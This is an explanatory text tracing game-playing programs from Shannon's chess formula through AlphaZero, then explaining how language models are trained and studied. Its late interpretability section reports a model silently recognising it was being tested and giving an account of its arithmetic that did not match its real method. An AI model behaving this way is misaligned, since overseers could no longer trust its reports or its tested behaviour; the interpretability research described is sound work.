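Suppose White has a rook and four pawns, and Black has a bishop and six pawns. One of White's pawns is isolated, and White has 35 legal moves to Black's 27. The formula gives 5 − 3 + (4 − 6) − 0.5 + 0.1 × 8 = 0.3, so White is ahead by about a third of a pawn. The values of the pieces come from chess players' experience, while the 0.5 and the 0.1 were Shannon's rough guesses. An evaluation function like this is a hand-written rule, just as the ghosts' targets in Pac-Man are, but the search applies it to positions the programmer never thought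 about.

The formula gives a misleading score in the middle of an exchange. If White has just captured Black's queen, the formula puts White nine points ahead, even if Black is about to capture White's queen in return. Shannon said a program should apply the formula only to quiet positions. Later chess programs play out the pending captures in a small extra search before calculating a score.

For a few games, an exact formula makes search unnecessary. In Nim, players take turns removing matches from piles. A program can tell who is winning by writing the size of each pile in binary and counting the ones in each column. If every column has an even number of ones, the player about to move will lose against correct play. For example, piles of 1, 2 and 3 are 01, 10 and 11 in binary, which makes two ones in each column, so the player to move is losing. A machine that played Nim perfectly already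 existed when Shannon wrote his paper, but he thought nobody would ever find such a formula for chess.

### Alpha-beta pruning

With alpha-beta pruning, a program can often skip part of the minimax tree without changing the result. In the table above, suppose it examines move A first and finds that A guarantees a score of 1. It then turns to B, where Black's first reply scores −7. The program can skip the other two replies, because Black can already hold White to −7 and A guarantees White more. For move C, the first reply scores 2, so C could still be better than A, but the second scores −6, so the program skips the third. It has scored six positions instead of nine and still plays A. Alpha and beta are the scores that each side can already guarantee.

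Alpha-beta pruning skips many more positions as the search gets deeper. With 30 legal moves per position, looking two moves ahead for each side produces 30⁴ = 810,000 final positions. In the best case, pruning leaves only about 1,800 of them to score, so the program can look roughly twice as far ahead in the same time. The best case requires examining the strongest moves first, so programmers put a lot of effort into rules for guessing which moves those are.

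McCarthy suggested the idea during the Dartmouth summer to Alex Bernstein, who was writing a chess program at IBM. Bernstein was unconvinced, but several other people later came up with the idea independently.

### Deep Blue and the argument about brute force

IBM's chess computer Deep Blue combined alpha-beta search with an evaluation function that people had designed. Garry Kasparov, the world champion, beat it 4–2 in February 1996 but lost the rematch 3½–2½ in May 1997. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, while a common estimate for Kasparov is two. Its strength also came from a large store of opening moves and from its ability to value a bishop differently in different kinds of position.

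IBM said on its website that Deep Blue did not use artificial intelligence. Korf (1997), in *Does Deep-Blue use AI?*, argued that IBM had confused artificial intelligence with imitating human thought, whereas the field had always included methods that no human uses. Researchers had developed heuristic evaluation and alpha-beta pruning in the 1950s largely to play chess, and Korf wrote that if any techniques deserved the name AI, these did. He suspected that IBM avoided the term because of its bad reputation. IBM did credit "expert systems", citing the stored opening moves, but Korf called these a rote table rather than a set of rules. European Union guidance on what its AI law covers still leaves out minimax chess programs.

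Korf's argument concerns AI as a field, but other commentators said that Deep Blue itself had no intelligence because it didn't understand chess and merely searched "blindly" through millions of moves. McDermott (1997), in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, called this reasoning faulty. He argued that any real explanation of intelligence has to break it into small steps that are not themselves intelligent, since otherwise it would leave intelligence unexplained. Each neuron in a brain carries out simple operations that show no intelligence. So the blindness of Deep Blue's individual steps doesn't prove that the whole program is unintelligent.

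People also objected that grandmasters don't search 200 million positions a second. McDermott asked how they knew, since we are unaware of nearly everything our minds do. He agreed that grandmasters probably don't search as Deep Blue does. But he argued that if a grandmaster's skill came largely from comparing the board with 10,000 positions studied earlier, we would call it insight, because the right comparison would just come to mind. A computer that checked the same positions one by one would look as blind as Deep Blue. McDermott compared denying that Deep Blue thinks about chess to saying that airplanes don't fly because their wings don't flap.

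McDermott nevertheless agreed that Deep Blue was not intelligent, or at most a "little bit" intelligent, because it was so narrow. It could win a game but couldn't pick up a chess piece or discuss the game it had just won. His reply defeats the objection that the search was mechanical, since that objection would apply to any computer program and perhaps to brains. But it doesn't show that a program that can do only one thing is intelligent. The airplane comparison is also weaker than it looks, because people agree on what counts as flying but not on what counts as thinking.

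Shannon foresaw this argument, writing that a skilful chess machine would force us either to admit that machines can think or to narrow our concept of thinking. Most people narrowed the concept, which is another example of the AI effect.

### Programs that tune themselves

Strong players and programmers designed the evaluation functions of programs like Deep Blue and carefully adjusted the numbers in them. By 1959, Arthur Samuel's draughts (checkers) program could already adjust its own numbers. Samuel reasoned that looking several moves ahead gives a better estimate than applying the evaluation function directly to the current position. When the two estimates disagree, the program should change the function to bring its estimate closer to the result of the search.

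Suppose the formula gives the current position a score of +2, but a search several moves deep gives −1. The formula's score was too high, so the program gives a little less weight to the features that counted in its favour and a little more to those that counted against it. Samuel had the program practise against another copy of itself, and it came to play draughts better than he did. He still wrote the list of features it could use, and the program learned how much weight to give each one.

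For decades, chess programmers had their programs learn an evaluation function, then used it in alpha-beta search. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) lists several examples. NeuroChess, from the 1990s, used a neural network with 175 hand-made inputs and won only 13% of its games against GnuChess, a free conventional program. Giraffe reached about the standard of an international master in 2015 by playing against itself. These programs couldn't compete with the best conventional ones, whose simpler formulas ran much faster.

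### AlphaZero

AlphaGo, a program built by Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, in 2016. According to *AlphaZero* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018), Lee had thought of AlphaGo as "merely a machine" that calculated probabilities, but one of its moves changed his mind, and he called the program creative. AlphaGo was still calculating probabilities when it chose that move, so calling a program "just statistics" doesn't tell us how inventive its play will be.

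AlphaZero, which followed in 2017, plays chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi. Its neural network takes a position as input and produces a probability for every legal move, which estimates how promising the move is. It also produces a value between −1 and 1, which estimates the result of the game for the player to move, with −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw and 1 for a win. This value replaces Shannon's formula.

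These outputs guide a method called Monte Carlo tree search. Instead of examining every move to a fixed depth, the program runs a series of simulations, each of which adds one position to the tree. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the steps for MuZero, AlphaZero's successor:

1. Starting from the position on the board, follow the most attractive move at each point until reaching a position that isn't in the tree yet.
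2. Add that position to the tree.
3. Use the network to estimate its value.
4. Pass this value back along the path and update the average value of every move on it.

The program picks the most attractive move at each point with a rule that *Chess AI* (2021) writes out in full. It chooses the move with the highest Q + U, where

U = C × P × √(total visits) / (1 + N)

Q is the average value, for the player choosing, of the positions that earlier simulations reached through the move. P is the probability the network gives the move, N is the number of simulations that have tried it, and the total visits are the sum of N over all the moves. C sets how much the program explores, and it rises slowly during the search. U is large for a move that the network gives a high probability or that few simulations have tried, and it shrinks each time the program tries the move.

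Suppose that C is 1 and that 100 simulations have passed through a position with three legal moves:

| Move | P | N | Q | U | Q + U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 70 | 0.10 | 0.6 × 10 / 71 = 0.08 | 0.18 |
| B | 0.3 | 25 | 0.15 | 0.3 × 10 / 26 = 0.12 | 0.27 |
| C | 0.1 | 5 | 0.05 | 0.1 × 10 / 6 = 0.17 | 0.22 |

The network rated move A highest at the start, so the search has tried it most. But B has done better on average, so the next simulation goes through B. If B then starts to do badly, its average result, Q, will fall and the search will turn to C, which it has hardly explored. When the time is up, the program plays the move it has tried most often.

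Alpha-beta search passes a single score up the tree, so one badly misjudged position can decide the move. Monte Carlo tree search averages over many positions. Silver and colleagues suggest that the network's errors then tend to cancel out, and that this may explain why a learned evaluation worked so well with Monte Carlo tree search when it had struggled with alpha-beta.

### How AlphaZero trains

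AlphaZero starts with random parameters and learns entirely from games against itself, using only the rules. DeepMind trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards, in this case the results of its games. After each game, the training procedure adjusts the network's parameters slightly to reduce this error:

l = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

Here z is the result of the game and v is the value the network predicted. If it predicted 0.3 and the player won, the first part of the error is (1 − 0.3)² = 0.49. The middle part compares the network's move probabilities, p, with π, the share of simulations that the search gave to each move. If the search in the table had stopped there, π would be 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, while p is 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. This part of the error is about 0.77, and would fall to 0.75 if p matched π. The last part keeps the parameters,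 θ, from growing too large.

The middle part uses the same idea as Samuel's program. A search gives better answers than the network alone, so the network learns to imitate the search. The next search then starts from a better network, and the cycle repeats.

AlphaZero played 44 million training games of chess in nine hours, using 800 simulations per move and 5,000 of Google's specialised AI chips. After four hours, it overtook Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess champion, which still used a hand-made evaluation function.

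AlphaZero won 28 games and drew 72 in its first match against Stockfish, but Stockfish had a fixed minute for each move and only one gigabyte of memory for storing positions. Silver, Hubert and colleagues report a fairer test in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, with three hours per game and processors like those Stockfish used in the computer chess championship. AlphaZero won 155 of the 1,000 games, lost 6 and drew the rest. It examined about 60,000 positions a second, while Stockfish examined about 60 million. AlphaZero also won when it had only a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time.

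The two programs ran on different kinds of chip, so we can't say exactly how much of the result came from the method rather than the hardware. But AlphaZero clearly gained far more from each position it examined. According to Silver and colleagues, a human grandmaster searches hundreds of moves per decision, AlphaZero tens of thousands and a conventional engine tens of millions. AlphaZero still did a great deal of searching, and its training took a lot of computation.

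DeepMind used the same learning method and network design for all three games but trained a separate network for each. *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that the network trained on shogi can't play Go well. McDermott's complaint about Deep Blue therefore also applies to each trained AlphaZero, but not to the training method.

### Chess without search

A network that learns from search might learn enough to play without it. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tested this at DeepMind in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, using a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. They had Stockfish estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in positions from 10 million games that people had played on the website Lichess. This produced about 15 billion estimates and would have taken a single copy of Stockfish about 8,864 days. They trained a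 network with 270 million parameters to predict the estimates.

To choose a move, the program runs the network once for each legal move and plays the one with the highest predicted chance of winning, without searching through the opponent's replies. It reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 against humans on Lichess in blitz chess, in which each player has only a few minutes. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles, almost the same share as AlphaZero with search.

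Memorising positions can't explain the network's performance on the puzzles, since only 1.33% of their starting positions appeared in the training data. Most of what it learned must therefore carry over to new positions. Ruoss and colleagues conclude that it learned to approximate Stockfish's search-based judgement.

Against other programs on Lichess, the transformer's rating was only 2299. Ruoss and colleagues think the gap may exist because humans may resign lost games that a program would play on, the two groups' ratings may not be comparable, and programs may punish the transformer's occasional mistakes more harshly. The transformer also sometimes failed to win from winning positions because several moves all looked like certain wins and it switched between plans. To prevent this, the team had Stockfish choose the move whenever the position was overwhelmingly won. Conventional search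 therefore helped finish some games, but only after the network had reached a winning position without it.

Search still makes programs stronger. Ruoss and colleagues also ran a tournament among chess programs and compared them by Elo rating. A player rated 400 points above its opponent should score about ten points for every one the opponent scores. AlphaZero's network was rated 1777 when it played its most probable move without search, and 2470 when it ran 400 simulations per move. The transformer was rated 2299, much stronger than AlphaZero's network alone but weaker than the same network with search.

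Other networks have since done well without search. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* studies a network from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source project that follows AlphaZero's method. The 2026 paper reports that the network plays at grandmaster level using only its move probabilities and beat a human rated above 2100 in all five of their games. Five games against one player is a small test, but the puzzle results of Ruoss and colleagues support the same conclusion.

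### Learned players in video games

Most video-game characters still follow hand-written rules, but a few commercial games include opponents that learned to play. Gran Turismo Sophy, which Sony built for its racing series, learned to drive through reinforcement learning. In 2021, it lost a team competition against some of the world's best Gran Turismo players and won the rematch a few months later. Since 2023, ordinary players have been able to race against it in Gran Turismo 7.

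Sophy had to race fairly as well as fast, because a fast driver that rams its rivals can still be no fun to race against. Its training therefore rewarded progress and overtaking and penalized collisions. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes Sophy as combining continuous control of the car with tactics and racing etiquette. Sophy shows how a studio can build some of Isla's concern for the player's enjoyment into training, though people still have to define good racing etiquette and express it as numerical rewards.

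Sophy can only play Gran Turismo. Luo and colleagues distinguish between reusing a learning method and reusing what a program has learned. AlphaZero reuses a learning method. So does DreamerV3, which learned more than 150 tasks with the same settings but trained a new network for each. Learning can be narrow even within a single game. Procgen, a set of 16 game-like environments, generates new levels automatically, so researchers can check whether a program has learned to play or has only memorised its training levels.

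Researchers have recently tried to build agents that play many games with one trained network. *Game-TARS* (2025) describes an agent that follows written instructions and plays using a single set of controls. Its training data included more than 20,000 hours of play, along with images, text and examples of using computers. In tests that included a first-person shooter, a 3D simulator and browser games, it beat general-purpose models of the time, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on various tasks.

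*NitroGen* (2026) covers more games, with 40,000 hours of video from more than 1,000 of them. Its developers extracted the players' actions from the videos automatically and trained a network to copy them, a method called behaviour cloning. On games it hadn't seen, its success rate was up to 52% higher in relative terms than that of a network trained from scratch, so a rate of 40% would become about 61% in the best case. The result shows that some of what the network learned in one game is useful in another, which was not true of AlphaZero's networks for chess and Go. Luo and colleagues caution that even after such broad training, a network still has to be adapted to each game, because the same button can do different things and the goals can differ.

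### Programs that combine all three

The strongest chess programs now combine search with a trained network. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) describes Stockfish 17 as the strongest engine of its time, using alpha-beta search with a neural network that evaluates positions. The network is small and highly specialised, and only a few of its inputs change when a piece moves. The program can therefore update its previous calculation instead of starting again, which makes it fast enough to search millions of positions.

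According to Ruoss and colleagues, Stockfish's network learned from the scores of an earlier version of Stockfish. That version scored positions by searching with rules of thumb about chess that people had written. A new search now uses the network.

It is therefore misleading to sort programs into rule-based, search-based and statistical ones, as if each program had to be one of the three. They are features that a program can have in any combination:

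| Program | What people wrote | Search during play | What it learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man ghost | The rules for targets and steering | One tile ahead | Nothing |
| F.E.A.R. soldier | The actions and their costs | Yes, for a plan | Nothing |
| Samuel's draughts program | The list of features | Yes | The weight of each feature |
| AlphaZero | The rules of the game and the search method | Yes | Move probabilities and position values |
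| DeepMind's 2024 transformer | The method for choosing a move | No, except for Stockfish's help in won positions | The value of each move |
| Stockfish 17 | The search method and its shortcuts | Yes | Its evaluation network |
| Gran Turismo Sophy | The rewards and penalties | No | How to drive |

In a statistical program, data or experience set some of the numbers. The program may also search or follow written rules, which we can learn only by looking at how it is built and what it does when it runs.

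## How a language model produces its output

A chess program takes a position and produces a move, while a language model takes a piece of text and produces a probability for every token that could come next. A token is a word or part of one. Software picks one of these tokens, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Repeating these steps produces everything a chatbot writes, including poems and computer programs.

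### From text to probabilities

The software first cuts the text into pieces called tokens. For example, a common method splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" (Keller and Eisenmann, *Understanding Large Language Models*, 2026). The pieces have to occur often, but they don't have to mean anything. Each has a number in the model's vocabulary, here 359, 71 and 66,291.

The model then looks up a vector, or list of numbers, for each token. Training sets these numbers, which can roughly encode the token's possible meanings. "Bat" has the same vector whether it means an animal or a piece of sports equipment, so the model has to use the surrounding words to distinguish between them.

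The model updates each token's vector (its list of numbers) through a stack of layers, each with two parts. The first part, attention, moves information from earlier tokens to later ones. For each token, the model calculates three more lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. To update "bat" in "the baseball bat", it multiplies the query for "bat" by the key for each token, number by number, and adds up the products. The higher the total, the more that token affects the update. The model scales the totals into weights that add up to 1, multiplies each token's value by its weight, and adds the results to the vector for "bat".

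Suppose two numbers in the vector stand for sport and animals, and "bat" starts at (1, 1). If "baseball" has the value (1, −1) and gets a weight of 0.8, attention adds (0.8, −0.8) to the vector for "bat". If we ignore the other tokens, the result is (1.8, 0.2), which is much closer to sport. In real models, single numbers rarely have such a clear meaning, and each layer runs several of these calculations in parallel.

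The second part of each layer, the feed-forward network, processes every token's vector separately. It multiplies the vector by a large set of parameters, sets negative results to zero or shrinks them towards it, multiplies again and adds the result to the vector. The next layer does the same with its own parameters.

After the last layer, the model uses the final token's vector to calculate a score for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. It raises the number *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides by the total. Suppose the text is "The guard opened the" and the vocabulary has only three tokens:

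| Next token | Score | *e* to the power of the score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| door | 3 | 20.09 | 0.67 |
| gate | 2 | 7.39 | 0.24 |
| letter | 1 | 2.72 | 0.09 |

The software could always pick "door", the most probable token, a method engineers call greedy selection. More often it draws at random according to the probabilities, so "gate" comes up about a quarter of the time. Dividing the scores by a number called the temperature changes the odds. At a temperature of 0.5, the scores double and the probability of "door" rises to 0.87. The software can also discard unlikely tokens. If it keeps only the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities total at least 0.9, "letter" drops out.

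These settings help explain why a language model can produce more than the average of the internet. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) traces the complaint that it can't to a confusion between the probabilities a model has learned and the particular text it produces. The probabilities still include rare continuations. Bland text usually comes from a low temperature, cautious instructions from the company and training that rewards generic phrasing.

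### Training on text

A model starts with random parameters, so its first predictions are useless. Training shows it real text and measures how badly it predicted each next token. The measure, called the loss, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next:

loss = −ln p(true next token)

The model gave "gate" a probability of 0.24, so if the text continued with "gate", the loss is 1.41. If it continued with "door", the loss is 0.41, and if it continued with "letter", the loss is 2.41. A model that gave the right token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero.

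The training procedure then calculates how a small change to each parameter would affect the loss, and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce it. If "gate" was the right token, this raises its score and lowers the other two. The change in scores is largest when the model gave the right token a low probability. If the scores moved to 2.34, 2.76 and 0.91, the probability of "gate" would rise to 0.55 and its loss would fall to 0.60. A real step is much smaller, because the same parameters are also used to predict every other text. Samuel's draughts program used the same principle, but Samuel chose the features himself, while a language model develops them during training.

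Nobody has to label the data, because the text already contains the right answers. The model can also learn from every position in a document at once. Both let developers train on enormous amounts of text.

Some of these predictions need little more than word counts. In *How important is language for human-like intelligence?*, Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten (2025) point out that a model can learn that "morning" often follows "Good" from how often the two occur together. But the token after "36 + 59 =" is hard to predict reliably without some way of adding. Lupyan and colleagues argue that a large enough model, forced to predict well, learns patterns in the words and also learns about the world that produced the text. The loss measures only how good the predictions are, so it doesn't show whether this has happened.

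### Training on instructions and rewards

A model that has only learned to continue text makes a poor assistant. Given a question, it might continue with more questions, because lists of questions are common on the internet. Developers therefore train it further on examples of instructions paired with good responses. This training usually uses the same loss as before, but on text chosen to show the behaviour they want.

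Developers also train language models with reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge the model's answers, and training makes the kinds of answer they prefer more likely. For problems with a checkable answer, such as a sum or a program that must pass tests, software can supply the reward. Suppose the model tries a problem ten times and gets it right four times, with a reward of 1 for each right answer and 0 for each wrong one. The average reward is 0.4. A simple version of the method subtracts this average from each reward, which gives right answers a weight of 0.6 and wrong ones a weight of −0.4. It then changes the parameters so that the tokens in right answers become more probable and those in wrong answers less so.

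After this training, the model still produces one token at a time, but its probabilities are now tuned to produce a good answer and no longer estimate how a text from the internet would continue. This makes them more like AlphaZero's move probabilities, which training shifted towards moves that had worked.

This later training changes the same parameters that hold the model's knowledge and skills, so Lin rejects some people's view that it is a removable safety filter on top of a neutral model. For example, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 refused topics such as the 1989 Tiananmen protests partly because of its training and partly because separate filters in the official app interrupted or overwrote its answers. Removing the filters would have left the trained refusals in place. Other groups could download the parameters, but they had to train or edit the model again to reduce those refusals.

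### Reasoning, tools and search

A language model does a fixed amount of calculation for each token, however hard the question is. Some sceptics, whom Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) cite in *What's the Plan?*, argue that such a system can't do principled reasoning on its own. The argument is much weaker if the model can write out intermediate steps before answering, because each extra token adds another round of calculation and the earlier steps stay in the text, where attention can use them. Developers now use reinforcement learning to train "reasoning models", which write many such steps before the answer. Keller and Eisenmann report that this improves performance on various tasks involving logic.

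A model can also act on things outside the text. The software around it lists the available tools, such as a web search or a program for running code, and the loop works like this:

1. The model writes a request to use a tool, in a format the software recognises.
2. The software runs the tool.
3. It adds the result to the text.
4. The model continues from the longer text, either with another request or with its answer.

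People call a model in such a loop an agent. GeneGPT, for example, gave a language model access to public genetics databases. It scored 0.83 on genetics questions, while language models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. Lin uses this result to argue that people should judge the whole system rather than the model alone. The result is weaker evidence of the model's own abilities because the databases held the information, though the model still had to write the right requests.

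In the agent loop, a coding agent runs a test, reads the error message and tries another change, much as F.E.A.R.'s soldiers replan when a door is blocked. But the soldiers' planner searches for a whole plan in advance, using preconditions and effects that a programmer wrote. Nobody writes these for the agent, and the model generates its next request in the same way as any other text.

In ordinary text generation, the software picks each token without comparing where the alternatives would lead, so it doesn't search the way minimax does. Written reasoning is closer to search, because the model can try an approach, find a mistake and go back to an earlier point. But it follows one line of reasoning at a time and, unlike minimax, isn't guaranteed to consider every important alternative.

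Researchers can also combine a language model with a real search. In FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, the model proposes many candidate solutions, often as computer programs, and a separate evaluator scores them. AlphaEvolve then develops the better ones further in a process modelled on evolution. On 67 mathematics problems, it matched the best known solutions in most cases and improved on several. Lin notes that this approach works best when a program can score the candidates against explicit criteria, and less well when people disagree about what counts as good.

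### What changes after training

Developers normally fix the parameters before they release a model, so it doesn't learn from conversations in the way AlphaZero learned from its games. Yet people often notice that a chatbot remembers what they told it. Lin explains this by separating three kinds of memory:

| Kind of memory | What it holds | When it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | Patterns from the training text and later training | Only when developers train the model |
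| Context | The conversation, documents and tool results that the model receives as input | With every new token |
| External memory | Saved notes, user profiles and files | When the software around the model saves or deletes something |

A chatbot that greets a user by name a month later is probably relying on external memory, meaning that the software saved the name and put it into the context. The company may also keep the conversations and train a later model on them, so even if the current model doesn't learn from a user's chats, the next one may.

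The context can change what the model does as well as what information it has. If a prompt contains "apple: red, banana: yellow, lime:", a model will usually continue with "green", even without an instruction to name colours. Researchers call this in-context learning. The parameters stay the same, and the effect disappears when the examples are no longer in the context.

### A model that learned the Othello board

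Researchers can examine a model's activations, the numbers it calculates while processing a text. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) asked whether a network that learns to predict sequences only memorises surface patterns or builds some representation of what produced the sequences. They chose the board game Othello because its board is easy to describe and it has too many possible games to memorise.

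In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a board of 8 × 8 squares. Each move must trap one or more of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. The legal moves therefore depend on the whole board. The network, Othello-GPT, received only lists of moves such as "C5" and "D6", with one token for each of the 60 squares that players can fill. It learned to predict the next move without being given the rules or told which squares were neighbours. Its main training data were 20 million games of random legal moves, so it learned to make legal moves but not to play well.

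On games it hadn't seen, the trained network's top choice of move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To test whether it had memorised games, Li and colleagues trained another copy without any game that opened with C5, which removed a quarter of all possible games. That copy's error rate was still 0.02%.

They then trained a second, small network, called a probe, to work out the state of each square from Othello-GPT's activations. The best probe was wrong about 1.7% of the time, while the same kind of probe was wrong about 26% of the time on an untrained network. So the activations contained information about the board. But a probe can find information that the network never uses, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a complex probe might be working out the board by itself.

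Li and colleagues therefore changed the activations until the probe reported a different board, for example with one disc white instead of black. They then compared the legal moves on the altered board with the same number of the network's most probable moves, and counted the mistakes. Over 1,000 positions, the network made an average of 0.12 mistakes, whereas its predictions before the edit would have made 2.68. The edit also worked on boards that no legal game could produce, with 0.06 mistakes against 2.59. The network can't have memorised the right moves for those boards from its training games, so it must have been using the representation to find them.

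Othello-GPT's representation of the board turned out to be simpler than Li and colleagues had thought. They had found that a linear probe, which only multiplies the activations by fixed weights and adds them up, was wrong at least 20% of the time. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that this was because the earlier probes looked for black and white discs, while Othello-GPT represents discs as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. With these labels, a linear probe was right up to 99.6% of the time. A probe this simple is much less likely to be working out the board by itself. Nanda and colleagues could also change the network's moves by adding a single vector to its activations at each layer, which left an average of 0.10 mistakes.

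The board doesn't explain everything the network does. From about the middle of the game on, the network often computed the legal moves in a layer before the one where the full board could first be read. Nanda and colleagues suggest that when few squares are empty, the network may also use shortcuts that don't need the whole board.

Other researchers have repeated and extended the result. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello and found that all of them had learned the board layout. Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, trained each network on two versions of Othello with different rules. They could change a network's moves in one version nearly as well with a probe trained on the other version as with a probe trained on the same one. The network had therefore not built a separate representation of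 the board for each version.

### Does the representation carry over?

A person who understood the Othello board could use that understanding for a new task, such as saying who has more discs. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether networks do this. They gave every board a random label, 0 or 1, trained a network further on a small sample of labelled games and then had it label others. Different sequences of moves can lead to the same board, and a network that works from the board should give those sequences the same label.

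The transformer that had learned Othello scored 0.70 on this test, where 1 is perfect. One that started from random parameters scored 0.71, so learning the game had not helped. On a second test, of whether they labelled different boards differently, the Othello transformer scored 0.62 and the random one scored 0.84. When Vafa and colleagues trained a network to output the board itself, it often got some discs wrong, but the wrong board frequently had the same legal moves as the right one. They suggest that the network had kept enough of the board to do the task it was first trained on.

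They found a similar gap in physics. A transformer with 109 million parameters learned to predict the positions of planets almost perfectly, even in solar systems it hadn't seen. They then trained it to predict the force on each planet and looked for a formula that matched its predictions. They got a different, nonsensical law of gravity for each of five samples of solar systems. When they did the same with a model that had the true masses, positions and speeds, they got Newton's law each time.

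These results are consistent with the editing experiments, which show that Othello-GPT uses a board when it predicts moves. Vafa and colleagues show that it doesn't readily use that board for anything else. A person who knows the board can use it for other tasks too, so saying that a network "has a model of the world" can overstate its abilities, even when it has a real internal representation. However, all these networks were small, and each learned from a single kind of data. A large language model learns from text about many subjects, and much of what it learns has to work across tasks, so we can't assume that it would fail in the same way.

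### Choosing a rhyme in advance

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) tested whether a language model, which produces one token at a time, can work out in advance where a sentence is going. Their paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, is a study of Claude 3.5 Haiku by its developer, Anthropic. They built a substitute for parts of the model out of 30 million "features", patterns of activity that often match a recognisable idea. They used the substitute to guess how the model reached an answer, then tested each guess by strengthening or suppressing features in the real model.

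One test asked a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Researchers found that features representing Texas were active before the model answered "Austin". When they replaced these with features representing California, the model answered "Sacramento". It had taken two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, without writing down the first. A more direct route from Dallas to Austin was also active.

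They also asked the model to complete a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". It wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. The researchers had expected it to choose the rhyme only when it reached the last word. When they suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a line about hunger as a powerful habit instead. In 25 other poems, they inserted features for an unrelated word, such as "green", and the model ended the line with that word 70% of the time, usually after changing the words before it to fit.

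Lindsey and colleagues found such features in only about half of the poems they examined, and their method gave a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They say the published cases are successes and a biased sample. Outsiders couldn't repeat the experiment because Anthropic doesn't release the model's parameters.

Maar and colleagues therefore used a simpler method to look for the same behaviour in 23 publicly downloadable models with between 1 billion and 32 billion parameters. They averaged a model's activations on lines ending in one rhyme, did the same for another rhyme, and added the difference between the averages to the model's activations at the end of a new first line. This changed the rhyme at the end of the second line and also the words leading up to it, for example replacing "where true joy will sing" with "bathed in golden light". In questions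 with a one-word answer, pushing a model towards a noun that begins with a consonant made it write "a" instead of "an" before the noun. They found signs of planning in all 23 models, though the signs were weaker in the smaller ones.

Planning of this kind usually reaches only a few words ahead. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, tested models with 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters and found that even the larger ones seldom planned far ahead in couplets, although they often identified a rhyme early. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) reports that information about the coming rhyme becomes easier to find at the line break as models grow, but that its strength varies a lot between model families. These experiments show that a model represents a likely ending early and writes towards it. None of them shows a model comparing many complete lines and choosing the best,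 as a chess program compares sequences of moves.

### Reasoning that a model doesn't write down

A model's written explanation may not match how it got an answer. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 along two paths at once. One path estimated that the total was near 92, and the other calculated that the last digit must be 5 because the numbers end in 6 and 9. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1. It had learned to do sums and to explain them separately, and its explanation copied what people write.

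Newer methods try to read such hidden steps directly. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe its activations in words and another to reconstruct the activations from the description. If the reconstruction is close, the description must have kept much of the information. Using this method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, they found cases where the model's activations indicated that it was in a test, although it didn't say so. The training doesn't directly reward accurate descriptions, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods.

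In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues identify a small set of internal patterns that each correspond to a word the model could use but isn't necessarily writing. According to Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), Claude can report these patterns when someone asks what it is thinking about, and can change them on request, but it is much less able to report the rest of its processing. Anthropic's researchers didn't design the patterns, which developed during training. They compare the patterns to thoughts that people can put into words, but take no position on whether the model has any experience.

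These methods are still far from fully explaining any large model. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey writes that Anthropic's team has shifted from its long-term aim of explaining models completely towards more immediate safety work. One reason is that the company's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so the amount of reasoning in a model's visible text is becoming a worse guide to how much it does.

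### What "statistical" and "predicts the next word" mean

A language model is statistical because it learns its parameters from data and outputs probabilities. Each time it runs, it predicts the next word, or more exactly the next token. Lin accepts both descriptions and objects only to treating them as a complete account of these systems, as in "just autocomplete".

Models described as "statistical" can calculate their probabilities in very different ways. One kind is a table of how often each word follows another. Othello-GPT is also statistical, but it works out the state of the board and uses it to choose legal moves. We can tell the two apart only by testing them on new cases or by looking inside. A statistical model's output need not be vague or unreliable, since a model can assign a probability very close to 1 to the right answer to a sum.

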